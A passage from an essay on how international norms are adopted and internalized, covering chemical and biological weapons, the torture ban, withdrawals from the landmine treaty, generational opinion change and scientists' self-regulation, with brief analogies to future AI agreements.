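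A reviewing lawyer usually asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. If the review comes early, designers can still fix a problem, and no service has yet built its plans around the weapon. However, only a minority of the protocol's members are known to have a formal procedure. The reviewers work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and governments rarely publish the results.

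Officers who will never read a treaty learn its rules from military manuals. The US Army's 1956 manual on the law of war stated that no treaty in force for the United States restricted gas warfare. This was correct until the United States joined the Geneva Protocol in 1975, and the Army replaced the passage the next year. The new text gave officers a legal reason to question an order to use gas, which they did not have under the old one.

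President Gerald Ford's 1975 executive order on tear gas and similar agents shows how such instructions can bind people who dislike them. It renounced their first use in war, except to save lives in defensive situations such as rescues. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress that the rules on these agents were a "straitjacket", but he was still trying to work within them. By Hurd's definition, the Defense Department had internalized this part of the norm even though Rumsfeld had not.

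### Measuring whether a norm matters at home

In 2000 the political scientists Andrew Cortell and James Davis proposed measuring how much an international norm matters in a country's politics, which they called its domestic salience. They look for the norm in political debate, national institutions and policy. Salience is low if people invoke the norm but nothing else changes. It is moderate if the norm has affected some institutions and policies but still competes with others that conflict with it. It is high if officials take the norm for granted and have to justify any departure from it.

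Cortell and Davis also describe four ways for a norm to enter a country's politics. Leaders may endorse it in speeches and then be held to what they said. Domestic groups may find that it serves their interests. Existing institutions may give its supporters access to decision-making. Officials may also absorb it through repeated contact with foreign colleagues. All four work better when the norm fits beliefs already common in the country, which Cortell and Davis call cultural match.

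By these measures, the chemical weapons norm had moderate salience in the United States in 1985. Even supporters of binary weapons argued for them as a deterrent, not as a way to start a gas war. But the law that ordered the destruction of old weapons also allowed new ones. By 2023, debate, institutions and policy all supported the norm. When the last rocket had been destroyed, a senior official of the U.S. Department of Defense spoke of a "moral obligation" to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

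Debate is the least reliable of the three indicators. People may rarely mention a norm they all accept, and they may invoke it most often when it is in danger. Americans argued about the prohibition of torture far more after 2001 than before.

### When the institution stays and the commitment weakens

That prohibition was already part of American law. The United States had joined the Convention against Torture and in 1994 made torture abroad a federal crime. In August 2002, however, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as that of organ failure or death. The CIA relied on their advice when it waterboarded prisoners. The administration kept saying publicly that the United States did not torture, so it appeared to dispute only how the norm applied, but its secret policy came close to abandoning the norm. The opinion came from the office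 whose legal interpretations bind the rest of the executive branch. The more a government relies on such an office to interpret the law, the more it matters who runs it, as Japan found when Abe chose a new head for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau.

The Justice Department withdrew the opinion in 2004, and in 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody. In *Why Transnational Law Matters*, Koh (2006) treats that ban as an explicit step towards internalizing the norm, but notes that people still disputed whether the government had given up torture. The 2005 law also limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's own manual, and in 2015 Congress extended that limit to the CIA. The legal system that had helped the government evade the norm also helped to restore it, but this took more than a decade.

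The law that implements a treaty can also weaken it from the start. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Congress thus accepted the ban on chemical weapons more fully than the system for verifying compliance.

Under Assad, Syria's compliance had even less substance. Syria had a National Authority and submitted declarations, but it never reported an implementing law. On 15 June 2026 the new authorities added facilities, munitions, materials and storage sites to Assad's original declaration, according to the monitoring group SNHR. Assad's government had hidden some of its chemical weapons for more than a decade while its National Authority was responsible for reporting them to the OPCW.

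## Two bans that did not hold: Soviet biological weapons and the landmine treaty

Unlike Assad's government, the Soviet Union faced no inspectors. It helped write the treaty that banned biological weapons, then greatly expanded its own programme while keeping all of it secret.

### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of a treaty to ban them everywhere, and both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins for hostile purposes, and must destroy any such weapons they have.

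The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted the lack of inspections partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. They also doubted that inspections would work, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb.

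The Soviet leadership, by contrast, decided some time between 1969 and 1971 to build a very large new programme, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but with microbes found in nature. The new programme would use genetic engineering to make strains better suited to war.

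Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly fifty institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution took part, including the health and agriculture ministries.

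Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, seems to have done most to bring this about. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West, and is said to have remarked that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. Zilinskas bases this account largely on interviews with scientists who were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. The official papers are still secret, so the leaders' motives are partly guesswork.

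### What the scientists were told

Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism, but others believed it.

The claim was false, but people in Moscow had some reasons to find it plausible. In 1970 an American army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons", which would exploit genetic differences between populations, and Soviet officers tended to assume that a military journal printed only what its government approved. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff later reported that the FBI had fed Soviet intelligence false stories about secret American work on biological weapons. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons centre in August 1972, he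 complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must still have known the truth.

A scientist who believed the briefings could break the treaty and feel that he was defending his country, much as German officers had in the 1920s. He had no way to check them. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to the old American sites and saw that they were derelict or had other uses. By his account, this convinced him that his superiors had misled him, and he left for the United States the next year. He had reasons to present himself well, but if his account is right, a similar visit in the 1970s might have made the programme harder to staff.

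### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, a city of more than a million people. At least 66 people died. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records.

The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the site, and Western scientists disagreed about whether to believe the meat story. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found it plausible. He took a team to the city in 1992, and he and his colleagues published their results in *Science* in 1994. They mapped where the victims were on the day of the release and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes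 hidden from the KGB for thirteen years, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Britain and the United States protested in private in May 1990. The programme's managers wrote the Soviet reply, and Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him he knew that nothing in it was true. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered the work to stop and admitted that the programme had broken the convention. Officials under Vladimir Putin have since gone back to calling it purely defensive, and the US State Department has said in recent years that Russia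 has an offensive programme again.

### Who could have objected

Inspections might have exposed the programme, but Germany cheated despite the Versailles commissions' inspectors, and Syria despite the OPCW's. A bigger difference between the Soviet case and the successful ones is who knew about the rule and could defend it.

Opponents of chemical and biological weapons in the United States could use newspapers, congressional hearings and lawsuits, but in the Soviet Union hardly anyone outside the programme knew that it existed. It was classified more highly than even the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal. The Politburo left military planning to the General Staff, and a Soviet analyst whom Zilinskas quotes recalled "essentially no political oversight" of it. Smirnov's critics inside the defence ministry argued with him, but about whether the weapons worked. The Communist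 Party controlled appointments to senior scientific posts, so a scientist who refused to take part risked his career and had no independent body to turn to.

Some people evidently knew something was wrong. Abramova and Grinberg kept the evidence, Karpov recognized the lie, and Pasechnik left. But they had no safe way to act while the Soviet system was intact. A government can sign a treaty that no one in the country is able to invoke against it, and the treaty then cannot enter domestic politics in any of the ways Cortell and Davis describe.

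### How the landmine ban spread

The landmine treaty had a far more public start. By the mid-1990s, UN talks had produced only modest limits on mines, because every state had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted fifty governments in Ottawa and invited them to return within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. By May 1997 about sixty states supported the ban, which put it at Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point. On 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed it, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

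Members of the landmine treaty promise never to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. They have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that even the United States, which never joined, used such mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, between the treaty's entry into force and 2024.

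Axworthy and his allies moved fast because they did not wait for governments that disagreed. Russia, China and the United States stayed out, although Finnemore and Sikkink had counted mine producers among the states whose support a ban most needs. Every member therefore gave up a weapon that a future enemy might keep. This mattered little to Canada but more to Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia.

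### Five countries leave

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty because threats from Russia and Belarus had grown (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister followed in April. A member can leave the treaty six months after notifying the United Nations.

| Country | Joined | Parliament approved exit | Gave notice | Left |
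|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Finnish parliament voted 157 to 18 for withdrawal on 19 June (Opanasenko, *Finland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*), and the other four parliaments also approved it by large majorities. "Protection against the Russian threat takes priority," Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, said in a statement (quoted in Stars and Stripes, 2025). Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called the decisions difficult but said his country had to consider every means of deterrence (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Finland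 said it still supported the treaty's humanitarian goals and would keep paying for mine clearance abroad.

These were the first withdrawals from the treaty to take effect, and preparations to make mines soon followed. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the Finnish armed forces want a million mines from domestic manufacturers for about 100 million euros, with production starting in 2028. A colonel at army headquarters said that work on the purchase began as soon as Finland's withdrawal took effect in January. Poland has been consulting manufacturers about deliveries of millions of mines, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* (2026). Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to produce mines with Finland.

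The United States also loosened its rules on mines in December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended geographic limits on their use and ordered a new policy that would let commanders decide where to lay some types.

### Adopted while it was cheap?

Finland and Poland were the last two European Union members to join the landmine treaty. Finland had delayed for years because its army relied on mines to defend a long, thinly populated border. By 2012 the threat from Russia looked remote, and staying out had become embarrassing. Embarrassment is a typical motive for states that join late in a norm cascade. The Baltic states joined around the time they entered NATO and the European Union, when they had similar reasons to fit in.

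Finland did, however, give up a real military capability to join. It destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015, roughly as many as it now plans to buy. The ban therefore required more than the trivial commitments that Downs and his colleagues had in mind. But the government accepted the loss on the assumption that Finland would not soon need the mines. When that assumption failed, fewer than one in nine of the members who voted wanted to keep the ban. By Stinchcombe's test, the ban had too few defenders in Finland.

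Norway also borders Russia but announced in 2025 that it would stay in the treaty, which makes it harder to attribute the withdrawals to the Russian threat alone. Norway had campaigned for the ban from early on and hosted the negotiations that produced the final text, so its politicians had more of their reputation invested in it. But its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, which could also help explain its decision. The comparison is consistent with the idea that early supporters internalize a norm more deeply than those who join once it is popular, but cannot establish that they do.

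The five governments do seem to have internalized the duty to leave a treaty properly. They held votes, gave notice and waited six months. The United States did much the same when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the treaty point out that nearly everyone else has stayed. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and 2026, and that the treaty still has 162 members. At their meeting in December 2025, the members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

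Most of those 162 states have no hostile army on their border and have given up little by staying, which makes the count less reassuring. Lebanon, which joined in May 2026 after years of fighting on its territory, is a better example. But mines have injured many Lebanese, and its army does not plan to stop an invasion by laying more. Most of the members on NATO's eastern flank that border Russia and fear a Russian ground attack have left the treaty.

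Campaigners worry that the damage will spread to other rules. Wareham and Lodenius (2025), in *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk*, argue that leaving threatens to erode basic principles of international humanitarian law. Lithuania's departure from the separate treaty on cluster munitions gives this some support. It took effect in March 2025, twelve days before the four defence ministers made their recommendation. But fear of Russia could explain both decisions without either having caused the other.

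### Cheating in secret and leaving in the open

The Soviet Union could also have left the Biological Weapons Convention lawfully, since the treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. But signing the treaty improved relations with the West when Brezhnev wanted Western credit and technology, and without inspections a secret breach was unlikely to be discovered.

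The secret Soviet breach was much more dangerous for other countries than the open withdrawals from the mine ban. For seventeen years they planned their defences on a mistaken belief about Soviet weapons, whereas both Russia and Finland's allies had notice that Finnish mines were coming back. But the open withdrawals may do more damage to the norm they reject. Soviet leaders never said that biological weapons were acceptable, and Yeltsin acknowledged the breach, so by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard the norm against those weapons survived largely intact. The five governments that left the mine ban openly argue that it is wrong for countries in their position, an argument that any government with a threatening neighbour can repeat.

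Their openness may have as much to do with their political systems as with respect for law. A government that needs a parliamentary vote and wants half a dozen private firms to compete for the order would struggle to rebuild a mine stockpile in secret, whereas the Soviet government needed neither a vote nor private bidders for its biological weapons program.

Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty, because a member that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. So in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. The other members rejected the suspension, and the campaigners' annual survey found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine remains a member in breach of the treaty, while Finland, which is at peace, can prepare to make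 mines without breaking any rule. The drafters kept withdrawal from taking effect during a war, when a state would most want to leave, and anyone writing an exit clause for an AI agreement faces the same choice.

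## How long internalization takes and what generational turnover does

The landmine ban spread very quickly, yet five countries have since left it. How quickly governments adopt a rule is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold. Three processes run at different speeds: states adopt a rule, they build it into laws, agencies and political habits, and people come to believe in it. The order can vary, and a rule can spread around the world without the other two processes ever happening.

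### Adoption and anchoring

The spread of women's suffrage is unusually well documented. Finnemore and Sikkink start the count in 1848, when campaigners for women's rights met at Seneca Falls in New York State. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, over eighty years later, a pace of about one every four years. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, or more than two a year.

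The reasons for adopting women's suffrage also changed. Before 1930, countries introduced it only under strong pressure from their own campaigners, but afterwards some governments did so even though nobody at home was demanding it. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) studied 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that national politics mattered less over time and international links mattered more. Some late adopters were also new states, which could write equal voting rights into a first constitution without taking a privilege away from existing voters. Late adoption was fast partly because governments had fewer people to persuade.

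Anchoring usually takes longer and is harder to date. The dates below are judgements about when it became difficult for a government to abandon the rule.

| Rule | Adopted | Anchored | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament of Germany under Versailles | 1920 | Never; Germany repudiated it in 1935 | – |
| Japan's Article 9 | 1946 | About 1960, when the ruling party shelved amendment | 14 |
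| West Germany's renunciation of weapons of mass destruction | 1954 | 1975, when it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 21 |
| Chemical weapons ban | 1899 | 1997, when the full ban took effect | 98 |
| Biological weapons ban in the Soviet Union | 1972 | Never | – |
| Landmine ban in Finland | 2012 | Not firmly; Finland left in 2026 | – |
| Non-use of nuclear weapons | 1945 | No treaty binds the nuclear powers | – |

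How long internalization took for chemical weapons depends heavily on where the count starts. Counting from the Geneva Protocol of 1925 gives 72 years. In Japan, legal protection came before public belief, because opponents of amendment held the third of Diet seats needed to block it, which kept the constitutional clause in place while opinion changed. Non-use of nuclear weapons, by contrast, became a habit with almost no law behind it.

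### Conversion and replacement

Opinion in a country can change through conversion, in which people change their minds, or through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with other views take their place. A cohort is everyone born in the same period.

A simple example shows how slow replacement is. Suppose that 30 percent of the adults alive when a rule arrives accept it, that 80 percent of those who grow up afterwards do, and that newcomers replace one-sixtieth of the adult population each year. After t years the new cohorts make up t/60 of all adults, so the share of the population that accepts the rule is

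A(t) = 0.30 × (1 − t/60) + 0.80 × (t/60) = 0.30 + t/120

This reaches one half when t is 24, and it takes the full sixty years to reach 80 percent.

If some older people change their minds, so that acceptance among them rises by c each year, the 0.30 in the formula becomes 0.30 + ct, and the halfway point comes sooner.

| Conversion among the older cohorts | Years until half of all adults accept the rule |
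|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| 0.25 percentage points a year | 20 |
| 0.5 points a year | 17 |
| 1 point a year | 12 |
| A single jump of 10 points at the start | 15 |

The result also depends on how much the generations differ in their views. If only 60 percent of newcomers accept the rule, replacement alone takes 40 years to bring acceptance to half, and if the young think like their elders, replacement does not change acceptance at all. In occupied Germany, people under 30 were more attached to Nazism than average, so for some years turnover would have worked against the new order.

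Generational turnover replaces about one-sixtieth of the population each year. It can therefore move opinion by at most 1.7 points a year, even if everyone who dies opposed the rule and every newcomer supports it. Anything faster must come from people changing their minds or from noise in the polls. Support for amending Article 9 in Jiji's polls rose six points in a single year, which is too fast for turnover to explain.

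Switzerland is a cleaner case, because male voters there had to approve women's suffrage. They rejected it by two to one in 1959 and accepted it by nearly the same margin in 1971, so support rose by about 33 points in twelve years. Generational replacement at the rate in the example could have accounted for at most 20 of those points. The rest came from men who had changed their minds or from opponents who no longer voted.

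### East and West Germans after 1990

The division of Germany was close to an experiment on how long a political system influences the people who lived under it. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey that re-interviews the same households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said whether the state, private forces or both should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people in need of care. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to choose the state, and the difference was greatest among the oldest, who had lived longest under communism.

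East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, and the two economists expected the gap to close in one to two generations. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their working paper, puts this at 20 to 40 years. It also reports that about a third of the gap came from the East being poorer and gaining more from redistribution, so that part reflects self-interest more than belief.

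That forecast now looks too optimistic. In 1997 East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to want the state in charge, depending on the question. The gap shrank by roughly 4 to 6 points by 2002 and then hardly moved on most questions. Between the panel's 2002 and 2017 surveys, the gap on care for the sick narrowed by only 1.5 points. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close.

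Because some people answered in all three years, we can separate the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of younger people replacing older ones. Among those who answered every time, the gap narrowed at first but did not narrow significantly further after 2002. Nearly all the later change came from younger people replacing older ones.

Replacement was also less thorough than the simple example assumes. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to favour the state on two of the five questions, although they had never lived under communism. Being born in the eastern states made no detectable difference once researchers accounted for where the parents came from. The sample was under 900 people, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it would mean that newcomers bring some of the old views from home.

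Some economists doubt that the two Germanies were alike before the division, and many people who disliked communism left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The gap in views between East and West Germans grows with the number of years people spent under communism, which partly answers this objection. But West Germans also became more favourable to the state after 1997, so the gap did not narrow only because East Germans adopted western views. Welfare policy also affects people's incomes, whereas most voters lose nothing personally from a ban on nerve gas, so they might come to accept one more easily.

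### Children schooled under Nazism

The regime people grow up under can shape their beliefs long after it ends. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 with 5,300 respondents of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews.

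About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 4 percent of the whole sample. After allowing for education and other characteristics, the difference between this cohort and everyone else was 5.8 percentage points. Old age cannot explain the difference, because people born in the 1910s and 1920s were less extreme. The youngest members of the cohort were six when the war ended.

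Women born in the 1920s were also more likely than average to be committed anti-Semites, but men born in that decade were not. Voigtländer and Voth think the men differed because many of the most fanatical volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and died before they could be surveyed.

Schools seem to have mattered more than the mass media. Places with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members did not show a larger effect in the cohorts that grew up under Hitler. But every child went to school and nearly all had to join the Hitler Youth, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with, and the case for schooling rests on ruling out the alternatives. Indoctrination worked best in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912, which fits Cortell and Davis's idea of cultural match.

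The effect also extended to later generations. In towns where the 1930s generation was most extreme, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than the older voting record would predict.

This makes West Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons harder to explain by generational change. In 1990, when hardly anyone in West German politics still objected to it, people born in the 1930s were between 51 and 60 and held many of the senior posts. Helmut Kohl, the chancellor whose government reaffirmed the promise, was born in 1930. Racial prejudice is not the same as a liking for armaments, and nine in ten of this generation were not committed anti-Semites. Still, the renunciation became uncontroversial while people who had gone to school under Hitler were running the country, so either they had changed their minds about nuclear weapons or they had never cared much about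 having them.

### How much adults change

Panel studies can measure conversion directly because they ask the same people the same questions over several years. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* compares two models of adult opinion. In the first, adults keep revising their views as they meet new people and information. In the second, early experience settles their views, and later answers vary only temporarily. Across 183 questions from an American survey, the second model did better on 39 percent, and most of the rest showed little lasting change. People under about 30 changed more, as did answers on prominent issues such as gay marriage.

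Their panels covered only four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch 2023) used longer panels, some of which followed people for decades, and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. But the average person moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years (a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's answer and the average). If opinions follow a bell curve and everybody moves that far toward acceptance, the share of older people who accept a rule would rise from 30 percent to about 32.5 percent in a decade. In the earlier example, half of all adults would then accept the rule after 20 years instead of 24. In practice, some people would move the other way, so the gain would be smaller.

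Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the two studies, though they sound opposed, mostly agree if the question is how much people change rather than whether they change at all. They took 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, set aside short-lived fluctuations, and divided the remaining variation into differences that already existed between people and changes people made during the panel. Change accounted for 9.4 percent of that variation on the median question and no more than 26 percent on any question.

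This does not prove that childhood fixes people's views, because the existing differences reflect everything that happened to people before the survey began. For a 60-year-old, that could include forty years of adult experience. The results are a reasonable guide to conversion in fairly normal times, but a poor guide to conversion after the defeats of 1945, because nobody in these panels lived through total defeat and foreign occupation while researchers were following them.

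On more than 80 percent of the American questions, change accounted for a smaller share of the differences among college graduates than among other people. Senior officials and officers are mostly graduates, so a ministry's existing staff may take longer to accept a new norm than the country as a whole.

### When the witnesses die

Generational replacement can also remove a norm's strongest defenders. The number of officially recognized survivors of the atomic bombings (hibakusha) peaked at 372,264 in 1981, according to *Japan's Population of Atomic Bomb Survivors Falls Below 100,000* (2025). By the end of March 2026 it had fallen to 91,105, more than 8,000 fewer than a year before (Jiji Press, *Number of Hibakusha Drops to 91,100*). Their average age was 86.66, so the average survivor was about six when the bombs fell, and many can have only a child's memories of the bombings, or none.

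Atomic bomb survivors' organizations are running out of people. Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' national organization, plans to decide at its next general meeting whether to close down or hand its work to survivors' children and other supporters (Adnkronos' *Aging of Hibakusha Puts Nihon Hidankyo at Crossroads*). The Japan Times reported that in 2025 only 29 survivors in Hiroshima were still willing and able to speak in public. The city had trained about 240 "memory keepers", who learn a survivor's story and tell it in schools.

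Japan's norm against nuclear weapons has so far outlasted most of the living memory of the bombings. Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* reports a poll of adults in June and July 2026 in which 76 percent wanted to keep the three non-nuclear principles and 77 percent opposed sharing American nuclear weapons. Someone who was ten in 1945 was about 91 by then, so hardly any respondents can have remembered the bombings. They had learned the norm from parents, schools, museums and politics. Support for joining the treaty that bans nuclear weapons was weaker, at 55 percent, and had dropped five points in a year, again too fast for generational change to explain.

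Younger Italians are more open to nuclear use than older ones, but younger Americans are less likely than older ones to think the 1945 atomic bombings were justified. A 2015 Pew Research Center poll found that 47 percent of Americans under 30 thought so, compared with 70 percent of those aged 65 and over. The older Americans remembered the war, or had heard about it from their parents, and the bombs seemed to have ended it. Living memory therefore protects a norm only if people remember the harm the norm is meant to prevent.

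Young people in Japan seem more uncertain than hawkish. When the Nippon Foundation, a charity, surveyed people around the age of 18 in March 2026, far fewer than before felt that Japan was at peace, and many more answered "don't know" when asked about measures such as raising defence spending. In the panel studies, people of that age were the most open to lasting change in their views, so events in the next few years may affect them more than the loss of the survivors does.

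Generational replacement would erode a norm slowly. If 80 percent of older people hold the norm and only 30 percent of newcomers do, support takes 36 years to fall to half.

### What has produced faster change

Faster change has mostly come from groups much smaller than a national population. If an agency replaces a tenth of its staff every year and, as before, 30 percent of old employees and 80 percent of new ones accept the rule, half the staff accept it after four years. A new agency can move faster by hiring people who already accept the rule. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies for the work and staff them with like-minded ecologists. They also describe how staff slowed change at the World Bank, where the many economists resisted projects aimed at basic needs because they could not quantify the benefits.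 AI technology can change greatly within a year, so only turnover in small professions could keep up with it.

Writing a norm into international rules can speed up adoption by settling what counts as a breach and helping governments coordinate their response, but it is not essential. Latin America had an intergovernmental commission on women from 1928, yet women's suffrage spread in much the same way in regions without one.

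A shock can change the views of people of all ages at once, as happened in Germany after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, though support there for sending weapons has since fallen. The East Germans also changed their views mostly early on, but they had to keep living under the new system. After a shock passes, people can drift back unless someone changed a law, a curriculum or a budget while it lasted.

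## Limits that biologists set on their own research

In July 1974, eleven scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The signatories could not order anyone to stop. But molecular biology was then a small field whose leading figures knew one another, so it could adopt a rule in months, while a country might need decades.

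### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that joining genes was fairly easy, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks. Its members wrote the 1974 letter. Cohen and Boyer also signed it, although they had more to gain from the technique than almost anyone.

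The letter named experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would copy the DNA of animal viruses in bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Some participants, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. A session in which lawyers explained who might have to pay for an accident seems to have won over some of the doubters.

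In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American academic biology, turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions for its grants. Researchers who broke them could lose funding, and so could their universities. Companies did not have to follow the rules, though most said they would. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

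The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Researchers had tested the main fears. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did.

*Mirror Life*, a post on the Rogue Scholar blog archive, presents the technology writer Alexander Titus's argument that biologists, starting with recombinant DNA, have repeatedly called for bans because of imagined disasters that never arrived. The absence of disasters after 1979 supports his argument better than their absence before then, when the precautions themselves might have prevented an accident. But the NIH dropped most of the restrictions within a few years, so the false alarm did fairly little harm to biology.

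Biologists gave up little, which also limits what we can learn from the episode about internalization. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and nobody lost ground to a rival because everyone stopped together. The lasting norm was a duty to assess the danger and get approval before starting work, and American universities still have the review committees that the NIH rules created. The organizers of Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union's secret weapons laboratories did not depend on American grants.

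### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became practical after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In March 2015, a group that included Berg, his fellow Asilomar organizer David Baltimore and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna urged scientists not to try it in patients yet. That December, an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed that it was acceptable.

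He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced that a woman had given birth to twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to protect the children from infection. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents. It convicted all three of practising medicine illegally and sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan.

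Colleagues quickly condemned He Jiankui afterwards but had done little to stop him. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. Baltimore called this a failure of self-regulation. The scientists had no obvious body to report him to, and concern for reputation was a less reliable restraint than it seemed. He Jiankui admired Robert Edwards, a pioneer of in vitro fertilization whom many had condemned in the 1970s and who later won a Nobel Prize. A scientist who expects history to vindicate him may accept his colleagues' disapproval in order to be first.

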